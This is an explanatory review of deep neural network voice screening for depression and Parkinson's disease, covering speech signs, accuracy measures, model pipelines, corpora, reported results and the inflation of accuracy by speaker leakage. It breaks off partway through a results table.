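# Voice screening for depression and Parkinson's disease with deep neural networks: what reported accuracy establishes for clinical use

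## Speech changes, screening and the measures of accuracy

Voice screening is the attempt to find people who may have an illness from recordings of their speech. Depression and Parkinson's disease are among the conditions researchers have studied most. Much of the recent work uses deep neural networks, programs that learn to sort recordings into groups from examples whose group is already known. These examples come from a corpus, a collection of speech recordings with a label for each speaker, such as "depressed" or "not depressed". Voice screening is attractive because most people carry a microphone and few live near a specialist who has time to see them.

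*Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning using speech samples in depression* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 25 studies, six of which reported accuracy of 90% or more. *Performance of Automatic Speech Analysis in Detecting Depression* (Maran, Braquehais and colleagues, 2025) covered 105 studies, many of which used older methods. Pooled accuracy was 81% using the highest result from each study and 66% using the lowest, and the reviewers judged the technique not ready to be used on its own in a clinic. The value of these figures depends partly on how depression and Parkinson's disease affect speech.

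### Speech in Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's disease destroys nerve cells that supply dopamine to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select and start movements, including those used in speech. According to Wang and Max (2026) in *Disorders of the Basal Ganglia and Cerebellum*, up to 90% of patients eventually develop speech symptoms. The typical pattern is hypokinetic dysarthria, a disorder in which all the movements of speech become smaller. The voice grows weak, breathy or rough, and its pitch and loudness hardly vary. Consonants blur because the lips and tongue stop short of their targets. In a "p" or a "t", they don't close completely, and the voice may continue through what should be a brief silence. Vowels become less distinct from one another for the same reason.

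People with Parkinson's disease do not all have the same speech signs. In *Distinct patterns of speech disorder*, Rusz, Tykalová and colleagues (2021) recorded 48 newly diagnosed patients who had not yet taken medication for the disease. Half had fallen ill by the age of 50 and half at 70 or later, and each group was compared with healthy controls of matching age and sex. Both groups of patients had monotone pitch and loudness. Only the older patients had imprecise consonants and poorer voice quality, and only the younger ones had weak in-breaths. A harsh voice, slow syllables and a short-held vowel were associated with age, whether or not the speaker had the disease, while long pauses were associated with both age and disease. A network that relies on pauses or harshness may therefore be detecting old age, at least in part.

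Levodopa, the standard drug for Parkinson's disease, has mixed effects on speech, according to Wang and Max. They also cite a review of 47 studies of deep brain stimulation, in which 25 reported some improvement in speech and 27 some deterioration. They add the clinical observation that many patients do not notice how quietly they speak, but can reach a normal level when asked. Telling a patient to "speak up" could therefore remove the sign the recording is meant to detect. Speech is also not a simple measure of how far the disease has progressed, since *Pause characteristics of sentence production in Parkinson's disease* describes the relation between severity and speech impairment as inconclusive.

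### Speech in depression

The link between speech and depression is looser. Clinicians have described depressed patients as slow, flat and hesitant speakers for more than a century. *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression* (Menne, Dörr and colleagues, 2026) lists the features that recur in the literature as a narrower range of pitch, slower speech, more frequent pauses and lower volume. The usual explanation is psychomotor retardation, a general slowing of thought and movement. But *Natural Language Processing as an Emerging Tool to Detect Late-Life Depression* notes that early reports found these changes most consistently in melancholic and psychotic depression, the forms in which such slowing is prominent. Two people can also meet the diagnostic criteria without sharing a symptom, as Leal, Ntalampiras and Sassi point out in *Speech-based Depression Assessment*, so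 there is little reason to expect depression to affect everyone's speech in the same way.

Menne and colleagues asked 64 patients and 71 healthy controls at two German clinics to tell one happy and one unhappy story from their lives. The patients used more words than the controls, about 117 against 64 in the happy story and 175 against 72 in the unhappy one. Their total pause time was roughly double that of the controls or more, but so was the length of their recordings, and going by group averages, silence took up a little over half of the recording in both groups. Shimmer, a measure of how much the voice varies in loudness from one vibration to the next, was higher in patients than in controls at one clinic and lower at the other. In the unhappy story, the patients' average shimmer was almost identical at the two clinics, while the controls' average differed. The investigators attribute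 the reversal to recording conditions.

Slow speech has other causes. *Speech Features as Predictors of Momentary Depression Severity*, a pilot study of patients undergoing sleep deprivation therapy, linked faster speech and shorter pauses to milder depression, but also to better mood and more energy at the time of recording. Tiredness may well produce some of the same signs. *Speech analysis for detecting depression in older adults* lists slower speech and longer pauses among the features most often associated with depression, but Rusz and colleagues found similar changes with age alone.

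Temperament is harder to separate from illness. In *Multimodal digital assessment of depression with actigraphy and app*, people whose depression had remitted still articulated more slowly than controls. Their slower speech might be a lasting effect of the illness, or they might always have talked that way. According to *An examination of the language construct in NIMH's research domain criteria* (Elvevåg, Cohen and colleagues, 2016), background noise, the other speaker, social circumstances and individual factors also influence how a person speaks. A single recording cannot show whether a person's quiet, deliberate speech is a change from how they usually talk.

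### Speech tasks and labels

Investigators choose what participants say, and the choice determines which of these signs a model can pick up. Hecker, Steckhan and colleagues (2022), in *Voice Analysis for Neurological Disorder Recognition*, describe the main tasks:

- In a sustained vowel, the speaker holds an "ah", which exposes the steadiness of the voice with almost no demand on language.
- In rapid syllable repetition, usually "pa-ta-ka", the lips and tongue have to alternate quickly.
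- Reading aloud gives everybody the same words, so that differences in delivery stand out.
- Free speech leaves the words to the speaker, who might describe a picture or recount a memory.
- An interview is free speech with a partner, and brings in the questions and the manner of the person asking them.

Parkinson's researchers use the first two tasks heavily. Ibarra, Arias-Londoño and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Corpus (and Language)-Independent Screening of Parkinson's Disease*, had recordings of both tasks in four corpora, from Colombia, Spain, Germany and the Czech Republic. Depression researchers prefer free speech. In the review by Maran and colleagues, 76 of the 105 studies used it, 38 used reading and only two used sustained vowels. *Speech-based Clinical Depression Screening* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives some support for that preference. It compared a psychiatric interview,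 a conversation with a chatbot and reading aloud, and found that the chatbot conversation worked as well as the interview and that reading worked less well than either.

Each speaker also needs a label, which comes from a method called the reference standard. The labels for both conditions contain some error. For depression, the reference standard is often the Patient Health Questionnaire, in which people rate their own symptoms on eight items (PHQ-8) or nine (PHQ-9). A total of 10 or more usually counts as a positive screen. For Parkinson's disease, neurologists make the diagnosis and rate severity with the Unified Parkinson's Disease Rating Scale, which includes a scored examination of movement, and the Hoehn and Yahr scale, which sorts patients into stages.

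### Screening, diagnosis and monitoring

Papers in this field often speak of "detection", a word that covers at least three jobs.

Screening tests for a condition in people who have no diagnosis and may report no symptoms. Most of them are well, and those who are ill may be only mildly so. Evidence for a screening test has to come from such people, including those with colds, poor sleep and unrelated illnesses, and has to show that finding cases this way benefits patients.

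Diagnosis starts later, with a patient already referred because something seems wrong. If such a patient doesn't have Parkinson's disease, they are seldom perfectly healthy. They may have atypical parkinsonism, a group of rarer brain diseases with similar symptoms. *Parkinson's disease or atypical parkinsonism?* found hypokinetic signs in both groups, so these signs did not tell them apart. The atypical patients differed by also having spastic and ataxic features (strained or poorly coordinated speech). A model that separates Parkinson's patients from healthy volunteers could therefore be of no help to a neurologist deciding between Parkinson's disease and atypical parkinsonism.

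Monitoring tracks whether a diagnosed patient's condition is improving or getting worse. Evidence for this use must compare repeated recordings of the same people with changes in their clinical state. With monitoring in mind, Bauer, Gerczuk and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of Machine Learning-Based Assessment of Major Depressive Disorder*, collected 550 speech samples from telephone interviews with 267 people in routine care, using a structured clinical interview as the reference standard. A monitoring system may legitimately be trained on a patient's earlier recordings, which a screening system will not have.

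The standard study design, which Hecker and colleagues describe as the principal approach, compares patients who have a known diagnosis with healthy controls. This is a sensible way to find out whether speech carries any signal, but it does not reproduce any of the three jobs because it leaves out most of the people a clinician would be unsure about.

### Measures of accuracy

A test that sorts people into two groups can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. Nearly all the common measures come from counting those four outcomes, and a published model can serve as the example. Chlasta, Wołk and Krejtz (2019), in *Automated speech-based screening of depression using deep convolutional neural networks*, cut 15 seconds from each of 107 recorded interviews, turned the clips into spectrograms (pictures of the frequencies in a sound over time) and trained networks to classify the pictures.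 One network classified 21 of 27 test clips correctly. Sha, Qualter and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Detection*, list the study with an accuracy of 0.78, a sensitivity of 0.14 and a specificity of 1.0, values they took from the review by Liu and colleagues. Only one set of counts fits all of these numbers:

| | Model's answer: depressed | Model's answer: not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
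| Depressed on the PHQ-8 | 1 (true positive, TP) | 6 (false negative, FN) | 7 |
| Not depressed on the PHQ-8 | 0 (false positive, FP) | 20 (true negative, TN) | 20 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, here one of seven. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test clears, here all 20. Accuracy is the share of all results that are correct, here 21 of 27. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so both groups count equally whatever their size. Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It is zero for a test no better than guessing and one for a perfect test, and here it is 0.14.

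Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores of the two classes. The F1 score of a class combines precision, the share of people the model puts in the class who belong there, with recall, the share of people in the class whom the model correctly identifies. For the depressed class, it is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), or 2/8 = 0.25. For the other class, true negatives replace true positives in the formula, which gives 40/46 = 0.87. Macro-F1 is therefore 0.56.

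The next table compares these values with those of a hypothetical test that labels all 27 people "not depressed" and those of Menne and colleagues' speech model. That model was trained at one of their clinics and tested on 20 patients and 19 controls at the other. Its accuracy and macro-F1 are calculated from the reported sensitivity and specificity.

| Measure | Formula | Chlasta and colleagues | "Not depressed" for everyone | Menne and colleagues |
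|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Balanced accuracy | (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Macro-F1 | mean of the two F1 scores | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Youden's J | sensitivity + specificity − 1 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.27 |

The 2019 model has clearly higher accuracy than the 2026 model but scores worse on every measure that gives the two groups equal weight. It classified only one more person correctly than the imaginary test. Another network that Chlasta and colleagues tried also reached 78% accuracy, but its recall was zero, meaning that it found none of the depressed speakers. The model of Menne and colleagues instead produced many false positives, flagging 13 of the 19 healthy controls as well as 19 of the 20 patients.

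Accuracy misleads in this way because it depends on the mix of people in the test. If *p* is the share who have the condition, then

accuracy = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × specificity.

With sensitivity at 1/7 and specificity at 1, accuracy would fall to 57% if half the test group were depressed. It would rise to 96% if 5% were depressed, although the model would still miss six cases in seven. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy depends on how common depression is in the test group, but they consider their pooled accuracy safe from this effect because depression was neither very rare nor very common in the studies they included. That seems too relaxed, since the share of depressed participants in their eight pooled studies ranged from 17% to 76%, and at 17% a model that classified everyone as not depressed would be 83% accurate.

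The remaining measure, AUROC, cannot be calculated from the four counts alone. Most models produce a score, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which it counts as positive. Lowering the cut-off catches more cases but raises more false alarms. AUROC summarises performance across all cut-offs. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at each cut-off. It equals the probability that the model scores a random person with the condition above a random person without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A clinic has to work with one cut-off at a time, and a good AUROC does not guarantee a good cut-off.

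Youden's J counts a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. A test with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.57 would have the same J as the 2019 model but behave quite differently in use. J also does not measure predictive value, the share of positive or negative results that are correct, which depends on how common the condition is.

### From a reported accuracy to clinical use

An argument that starts from a reported accuracy and ends with a test in a clinic needs all of the following premises:

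1. The people in the test were new to the model.
2. The estimate is precise, which takes enough participants and an honest choice of which result to report.
3. The model responds to the disease and not to a circumstance, such as age or microphone, that happens to differ between patients and controls.
4. The labels are sound, and the signal is specific to the condition they name.
5. The performance transfers to people whom other teams recruit and record elsewhere.
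6. Where the condition is as common as it really is among the people tested, enough of the results are correct to act on.
7. Acting on them leaves patients better off than they would have been without the test.

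## How the networks classify a recording, and what they report

Investigators process recordings in many steps before they report an accuracy, and they make choices at every step. The example below follows a ten-minute interview with someone who may be depressed. Its settings are typical of published systems, but the network is a small one made up for illustration. Parkinson's researchers use much the same steps, usually on shorter recordings.

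### From recording to segments

A digital recording is a list of air pressure measurements. For *A Machine Learning Approach to Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening*, Zahir, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded patients and controls in a Korean hospital at 48 kHz, or 48,000 measurements a second. Ten minutes of sound therefore gives 28.8 million numbers. Many systems resample the recording to 16 kHz, which leaves 9.6 million numbers and removes all frequencies above 8 kHz. Resampling puts recordings from different devices in the same format and removes little of what makes speech intelligible.

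In the next step, diarization software works out who is speaking when, so that the interviewer's voice can be removed and only the participant's kept. *Speech Depression Screening via Multi-Scale Feature Enhancement and Emotion-Aware Contrastive Learning* uses a neural network for this step. The software makes mistakes, and *A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection* (2026) adds automatic rules to correct some of them.

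This step removes much of the recording. In one version of DAIC-WOZ, the collection of American interviews that depression researchers use most, sessions last 16 minutes on average and the participant speaks for 8.75 of them, according to *Manifestation of depression in speech overlaps with characteristics*. At that ratio, the ten-minute interview contains about 327 seconds of the participant's speech.

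The system then cuts this speech into segments, which the network classifies one at a time. At a common length of ten seconds, the interview yields 32 segments of 160,000 numbers each, with seven seconds left over. Cutting gives the network inputs of equal size and turns one interview into 32 training examples. Each segment gets the participant's label, so if the participant scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8, all 32 segments are labeled "depressed", even those in which nothing about the voice is unusual.

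Investigators can also balance the two groups by taking more segments from each speaker in the smaller group. *Hierarchical Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Depression Detection from Speech* (2025) describes training on the 46 longest utterances from each depressed speaker in DAIC-WOZ and the 18 longest from each non-depressed speaker. Across the whole corpus of 56 depressed and 133 non-depressed speakers, this would give about 2,600 utterances from depressed speakers and about 2,400 from the others. For testing, every speaker contributed 20 utterances.

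### The log-mel spectrogram

Some networks work on the 160,000 numbers directly. More often, the system first turns each segment into a spectrogram, in the following steps:

1. It takes a window of 400 samples, or 25 milliseconds, during which the mouth hardly moves. A Fourier transform measures how much energy the window contains at each of 201 frequencies, from 0 to 8,000 Hz in steps of 40 Hz.
2. It moves the window forward by a hop of 160 samples, or 10 milliseconds, and repeats the measurement. The number of windows that fit into the segment is (160,000 − 400)/160 + 1, rounded down, which is 998.
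3. It merges the 201 frequencies into 40 bands that are narrow at the bottom and wide at the top, because human hearing separates low tones more finely than high ones. The bands are evenly spaced on the mel scale, for which a common formula is *m* = 2595 × log₁₀(1 + *f*/700), where *f* is the frequency in hertz. On this scale 1,000 Hz is 1,000 mels and 8,000 Hz is only 2,840, so the lowest eighth of the frequency range gets about a third of the bands.
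4. It takes the logarithm of the energy in each band, so that loud vowels do not swamp quiet consonants.

The result is a 40-by-998 array of numbers, which can be viewed as a picture with time running from left to right and pitch from bottom to top. The window, hop and number of bands come from *The use of vocal biomarkers in the detection of Parkinson's disease* (do Sacramento, Garcia and colleagues, 2025).

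These settings affect which signs of illness the spectrogram preserves. A 25-millisecond window spans about three vibrations of a voice at 120 Hz, so it blurs the differences between successive vibrations that shimmer measures. A longer window separates neighbouring frequencies better but blurs the timing of consonants. Zahir and colleagues used windows of 2,048 samples, a hop of 512 and 128 mel bands, then resized each spectrogram to 128 by 128 pixels. They also made two other kinds of spectrogram with different frequency scales, reasoning that each shows detail that the others compress.

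### Convolution, pooling and the output

A convolutional network passes small filters over the spectrogram. A filter is a grid of weights, here three by three. At each position, the network multiplies the nine weights by the nine spectrogram values beneath them and adds up the products:

*y*(*i*, *j*) = max(0, *b* + Σᵤ Σᵥ *w*(*u*, *v*) × *x*(*i* + *u*, *j* + *v*)), with *u* and *v* running from 0 to 2.

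Here *x* is the spectrogram, *i* the frequency band, *j* the moment in time, *w* the weights and *b* a constant. The maximum replaces negative results with zero. A filter with positive weights in its left column and negative weights in its right column gives a large output wherever sound stops abruptly, as it does before a "p" or a "t". If a Parkinson's patient's voice continues through the consonant, the sound drops less and the output is smaller. The weights are set by training, not designed by anyone for this purpose.

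Each filter produces a map of its outputs at all positions. The network then shrinks the maps by max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in every block of two by two. The second layer of filters works on the pooled maps of the first and can respond to combinations of simple patterns. After the last layer, the network averages each map into a single number. For one segment of the interview, the array sizes are:

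| Stage | Array size |
|---|---|
| Ten seconds of sound | 160,000 |
| Log-mel spectrogram | 40 × 998 |
| First convolution, 32 filters | 38 × 996 × 32 |
| Max pooling | 19 × 498 × 32 |
| Second convolution, 64 filters | 17 × 496 × 64 |
| Max pooling | 8 × 248 × 64 |
| Average of each map | 64 |
| Output | 1 |

The network multiplies each of the 64 averages by a weight, then adds the products and a constant to get a total, *z*. The sigmoid function, *p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts *z* to the output *p*, which lies between 0 and 1. Papers usually call *p* the probability that the speaker has the condition. If training gave people with and without the condition equal weight, though, *p* is at best the probability in a population where half the people have it.

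This network has 18,881 weights, which are adjustable numbers that start at random values. During training, the computer compares the network's output *p* for each segment with the segment's label and calculates a penalty, which is −log *p* for a segment from the depressed group and −log(1 − *p*) for one from the other group. For a depressed speaker's segment, an output of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11, and an output of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.30. The computer then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this process many thousands of times.

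### From segment scores to one decision per speaker

The clinician needs one answer from the network's 32 segment scores for the interview. The simplest rule averages the scores and compares the result with a cut-off, often 0.5. Another applies the cut-off to each segment and takes the majority result. The two rules can give different answers. If 18 segments score 0.55 and 14 score 0.30, the majority result is "depressed", but the average is 0.44, which gives "not depressed". Some networks instead learn how much weight to give each segment.

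Researchers can calculate accuracy before or after this step. A test on 35 interviews like the example involves 1,120 decisions about segments but only 35 about people. *Speech Depression Screening via Multi-Scale Feature Enhancement and Emotion-Aware Contrastive Learning* reports results per patient, as a clinic would need.

### Image networks, recurrent layers and pretrained speech models

Most teams have too few recordings to train a large network from scratch. They can instead retrain a network that already classifies photographs, since a spectrogram is also an image. *Exploring Spectrogram-Based Audio Classification for Parkinson’s Disease* describes how Wodzinski and colleagues retrained ResNet, a widely used image network, on spectrograms of vowels from 50 patients and 50 controls. It reached over 90% accuracy on the validation data. Filters that respond to edges in photographs can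 also respond to the edges of sounds in a spectrogram. However, moving a sound up a spectrogram changes its pitch, while an object in a photograph is the same object wherever it appears.

The example network also handles time poorly, because each value in its last maps depends on only about 115 milliseconds of sound and the final averaging discards the order of events. A recurrent layer addresses this by going through the maps in time order and updating a running summary at each step. The most common type, the long short-term memory (LSTM), has adjustable gates that control how much of the old summary to keep. In the example, an LSTM would replace the averaging and go through 248 steps of 512 numbers each. According to *A deep tensor-based approach for automatic depression recognition from speech utterances*, Ma and colleagues combined convolution with an LSTM in this way in an early depression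 model. They balanced the groups by random sampling, whereas the later study instead penalized errors on the smaller group more heavily.

The newest approach starts from a network that other researchers have trained on large amounts of ordinary speech. In wav2vec 2.0, for example, convolutional layers turn the raw sound into one vector (a list of numbers) about every 20 milliseconds. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, then adjusts each vector using all the others. During pretraining, the computer hides stretches of the sound and trains the network to pick the missing content from a set of decoys. This requires no labels, so almost any recording can be used. For a ten-second segment, the smaller version of wav2vec 2.0 produces 499 vectors of 768 numbers each.

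Investigators can freeze such a model, leaving its weights unchanged and training only a small classifier on top with the patients' recordings. Or they can fine-tune it, using those recordings to adjust the speech model's weights as well. Fine-tuning lets the model adapt to disordered speech, which was probably rare in its original training data. But even the smaller wav2vec 2.0 has about 95 million weights, and the patient corpora are small. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) describes a frozen model with a light classifier as the typical arrangement for depression. In Parkinson's research, many teams fine-tune only the top layers, according to *Voice-Based Detection of Parkinson's Disease Using Machine and Deep Learning Approaches* (Sedigh Malekroodi, Lee and Yi, 2025), a review of 69 studies.

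### Hand-crafted features

All these networks learn what to measure from the training data. In the older method, experts choose the measurements and a simpler program classifies the results. One standard set, eGeMAPS, uses 88 statistics, such as averages and spreads, to summarise 25 properties of the voice over time, including pitch, loudness and the balance between high and low frequencies. For the ten-minute interview, these 88 numbers could replace about 1.3 million spectrogram values. A doctor can also interpret a result such as "pitch varies little", but not a high average in map 41.

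Ruvolo, Purohit and colleagues tried eGeMAPS on DAIC-WOZ in *Exploring the Complexity of Parkinson’s Patient Speech for Depression Detection task*. They trained on 107 interviews, tested on 35 and reached a macro-F1 of 0.74. Their method correctly identified 47% of the depressed participants and 97% of those without depression. A set of 6,373 features reached a macro-F1 of only 0.47. The organisers of an earlier competition had used the same 88 eGeMAPS features with a different classifier and scored 0.49, so the result did not depend on the features alone.

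Hand-crafted features remain common. They appeared in 57% of the evaluations covered by *Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning* (Muntean-Codrea, Nemeș and colleagues, 2026), a review of 34 studies that used clinicians' labels and kept each person's recordings out of the test data if any were used for training. Classical methods were the most common type of model in that review. Among the 69 Parkinson's studies, 28 used only classical methods, 29 used deep networks and 12 combined the two.

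### The main corpora

Much of the field relies on a few corpora. The counts below for DAIC-WOZ, MODMA, NeuroVoz and MDVR-KCL come from *Applications of speech analysis in diseases’ assessment, prediction and diagnosis* (2026), and most of the other Parkinson's details come from Sedigh Malekroodi and colleagues.

| Corpus | Speakers | Language | Task | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ | 189 (56 depressed, 133 not) | English | Interview | PHQ-8 of 10 or more |
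| E-DAIC | 275 | English | Interview | PHQ-8 of 10 or more |
| ANDROIDS | 118 (64 depressed, 54 controls) | Italian | Interview, reading | Psychiatrist's diagnosis |
| MODMA | 52 (23 depressed, 29 controls) | Mandarin | Interview and other speech tasks | Clinical diagnosis |
| PC-GITA | 100 (50 Parkinson's, 50 controls) | Colombian Spanish | Vowels, syllables, reading, monologue | Clinical diagnosis |
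| NeuroVoz | 112 (54 Parkinson's, 58 controls) | Castilian Spanish | Several speech tasks | Clinical diagnosis |
| MDVR-KCL | 37 (16 Parkinson's, 21 controls) | English | Reading and conversation by smartphone | Clinical diagnosis |
| Italian Parkinson's Voice and Speech | 65 (28 Parkinson's, 22 older and 15 young controls) | Italian | Vowels, sentences | Parkinson's diagnosis |
| UCI Oxford | 31 (23 Parkinson's, 8 controls) | English | Sustained vowel | Parkinson's diagnosis, method not documented |
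| UCI Istanbul | 252 (188 Parkinson's, 64 controls) | Turkish | Sustained vowel | Parkinson's diagnosis, method not documented |

In DAIC-WOZ, participants talk to Ellie, an animated interviewer controlled by a hidden person. E-DAIC adds more interviews, some conducted by software alone. DAIC-WOZ has a fixed split of 107 interviews for training, 35 for development and 47 for testing. The development set is for comparing versions of a model while it is being built. But the organisers of AVEC, the competition that made the corpus popular, withheld the test labels, so teams got into the habit of reporting results on the 35 development interviews, as *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* explains.

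PC-GITA is the most common Parkinson's corpus, appearing in 19 of the 69 studies that Sedigh Malekroodi and colleagues reviewed. The University of California, Irvine (UCI) distributes the two vowel sets as tables of measurements without the sound needed to make spectrograms, so a "deep network" for UCI data starts from hand-crafted features. Much larger Parkinson's collections include PARK, with 1,306 people reading one sentence on their own devices or in clinics, and mPower, with more than 5,800 people holding a vowel into a smartphone.

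### Reported results for depression

The most recent meta-analysis of accuracy, by Maran and colleagues (*JMIR Mental Health*, 2025), pooled the studies' highest and lowest results separately. An earlier meta-analysis, by Liu and colleagues (*Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*, 2024), covered only deep learning and pooled eight of its 25 studies.

| Pooled measure | Maran and colleagues, highest results | Maran and colleagues, lowest results | Liu and colleagues |
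|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Sensitivity | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

The accuracy in the 2024 review is six percentage points above the best figure in the 2025 review. Maran and colleagues note that their review, the later one, included conference papers, theses and older methods, while the 2024 review required journal articles with complete counts of right and wrong answers. Yet sensitivity and specificity differ by only two points each, in opposite directions, so Youden's J is 0.67 for both reviews.

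None of the columns headed by a high accuracy could describe a single test. Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, so it must lie between them in any one test group. The 2024 accuracy is above both, and the highest 2025 accuracy is below both. This can happen because reviewers pool each measure separately. In the 2025 review, different studies contributed to each measure, and a study's highest sensitivity could come from one model and its highest specificity from another. The table gives a fair idea of the level of results in the literature, but its columns do not show the performance of a typical system.

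The highest accuracies in the 2025 review also varied widely, from 0.29 to 0.99. By the review's estimate, about 97% of this variation reflects real differences between studies and experiments, such as their methods or participants, and only 3% reflects chance. Convolutional and other deep networks generally had higher best accuracies than the older methods. About a third of the studies used the DAIC-WOZ dataset.

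Results on that one corpus show a similar spread. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Depression recognition using voice-based pre-training model*, combined wav2vec 2.0 with a small classifier and reported 96.49% accuracy on their test set. *Improving speech depression detection using transfer learning with wav2vec 2.0* starts from the same speech model and reports an F1 score of 79% and a precision of 84%. Recent systems built on pretrained speech models have reached a macro-F1 of 0.80 to 0.83 on the development interviews, according to *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?*. Reported F1 scores on held-out test interviews from DAIC-WOZ or E-DAIC are more often between the mid-0.50s and the high 0.60s.

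Results also depend on the corpus. *Audio Frequency-Time Dual Domain Evaluation on Depression Diagnosis* (2025) applied one method to two corpora and found a markedly lower F1 score on DAIC-WOZ than on MODMA. Its authors suggest that the questionnaire labels and the single speech task in DAIC-WOZ may explain the difference. The two corpora also differ in language and participants, so the comparison cannot establish the cause.

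### Reported results for Parkinson's disease

Figures for Parkinson's disease are higher. In the review by Sedigh Malekroodi and colleagues, the best accuracies ranged from 68.56% to 100%, and the median was above 90% for classical methods, for deep networks and for combinations of the two. The reviewers did not pool the results because the studies differed too much. Pinto Neto and Pinho (2026), in *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers*, examined 44 voice studies, chosen mainly by citation count. The best models from each study had a median accuracy of 95.0% across the 43 studies that reported accuracy and a median AUROC of 0.97 across the 15 that reported AUROC. Four studies reported 100% accuracy.

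Two recent studies with accuracies near 98% used different methods. Zahir and colleagues analysed recordings from 112 patients with Parkinson's disease and 80 controls, who held a vowel and read 20 sentences aloud. They divided the participants into five groups and tested the network on each group after training it on the other four. A network given only mel spectrograms averaged 80.0% accuracy, and one given mel and two other kinds of spectrogram averaged 86.9%. Accuracy rose to 97.4% when the investigators added a measure of how well speech-recognition software transcribed each sentence. This measure is 100 × (1 − errors/characters), so five wrong characters in a sentence of 20 give a score of 75. Without the transcription scores, accuracy varied widely between the five groups, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. With them, the standard deviation fell to about six. Much of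 the final accuracy therefore depended on how well software could transcribe the speaker, which makes clinical sense because Parkinson's disease blurs consonants.

The highest of these figures, 98.65%, comes from do Sacramento and colleagues, who used the Italian corpus. They adjusted each recording to one second and calculated 13 mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, numbers that summarise the overall shape of the mel spectrum. They averaged each coefficient over the second, which removed all information about timing. A network with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units then classified the 13 averages. They repeated the procedure 1,000 times, each time with a new random split into training, validation and test sets, and they describe no step to keep one speaker's recordings in the same set. A support vector machine, a method that predates deep learning, reached 98.59% on the same recordings,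 and the difference from the network was not statistically significant. On UCI measurements from 31 people, the same type of network averaged 92.11%.

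## Whether the model has heard the person before

The Italian corpus that do Sacramento and colleagues used contains several recordings from each speaker. When investigators split such recordings at random, most people in the test set also appear in the training set, a fault called speaker overlap or speaker leakage. A network can then score well by recognising voices from the training set, which doesn't help in screening a new patient. A speaker-independent split avoids this by keeping all of a person's recordings in the same set.

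### How a random split gives the label away

The ten-minute interview in the earlier example yielded 32 segments. A random split with 80% of all segments in training puts about 26 of these in the training set and about six in the test set. The chance that all 32 land in the test set is 0.2³², which is effectively zero. Each test segment therefore has similar segments in the training set, recorded from the same person in the same room on the same day, and with the same label.

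Recognising the person is enough because each speaker in these corpora normally has only one label. Suppose a model identifies the speaker correctly in a share *q* of the test segments. In the rest, it mistakes the speaker for someone else at random and gives that person's label. If *g* is the probability that two different speakers have the same label, then

accuracy = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *g*.

In DAIC-WOZ, where 56 of 189 participants are depressed, *g* is about 0.58. A model that recognised 90% of the voices would reach 96% accuracy without learning anything about depression. One that recognised every voice would reach 100%, even with randomly assigned labels.

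A real network only has to learn which voices go with which label, without naming the speakers, and a hundred or so distinctive voices may be easier to learn than a faint sign that many patients share. The usual inputs also carry a good deal of information about identity. The network of do Sacramento and colleagues, for example, was given mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, which work well in speaker recognition, as Ozbolt, Moro-Velazquez and colleagues (2022) point out in *Things to Consider When Automatically Detecting Parkinson's Disease*.

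### Overlap with the amount of training data held constant

Simply comparing the two kinds of split can mislead, because they may also differ in how much data the model gets. Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed that difference in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* They joined every five consecutive utterances of each DAIC-WOZ participant into one segment, which gave 6,545 segments from 189 people. They picked 38 of these people at random and set aside half of each one's segments, 714 in all, as the test set for every model.

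The training set for the speaker-independent condition contained 5,117 segments from the other 151 people. For the overlap condition, 714 of those segments (14%) were replaced with the same number from the unused halves of the 38 test speakers' interviews.

Yeh and colleagues tried three designs. The first put a linear classifier on the last layer of wav2vec 2.0, and the second used a weighted sum of all its transformer layers. The third combined XLS-R, a multilingual relative of wav2vec 2.0, with the hand-crafted eGeMAPS features. They tested each design both with the speech model frozen and with it fine-tuned.

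They also ran each version with and without adversarial training, a method meant to remove information about the speaker's identity. It adds a second classifier, trained to identify the speaker from the network's internal representation. Training reverses the correction signal from this classifier before applying it to the speech model, which shifts the model's weights in the direction that makes speakers harder to tell apart. The table gives the share of test segments that each version classified correctly and how often the speaker could be identified in the overlap condition.

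| Design | Speech model | Adversarial training | Accuracy, new speakers | Accuracy, overlap | Speaker identified, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, last layer | Frozen | No | 54.06% | 76.75% | 95.94% |
| wav2vec 2.0, last layer | Frozen | Yes | 57.59% | 75.85% | 93.78% |
| wav2vec 2.0, last layer | Fine-tuned | No | 58.74% | 97.65% | 90.95% |
| wav2vec 2.0, last layer | Fine-tuned | Yes | 62.36% | 94.78% | 67.25% |
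| wav2vec 2.0, all layers | Frozen | No | 64.47% | 76.26% | 96.22% |
| wav2vec 2.0, all layers | Frozen | Yes | 55.90% | 79.55% | 89.36% |
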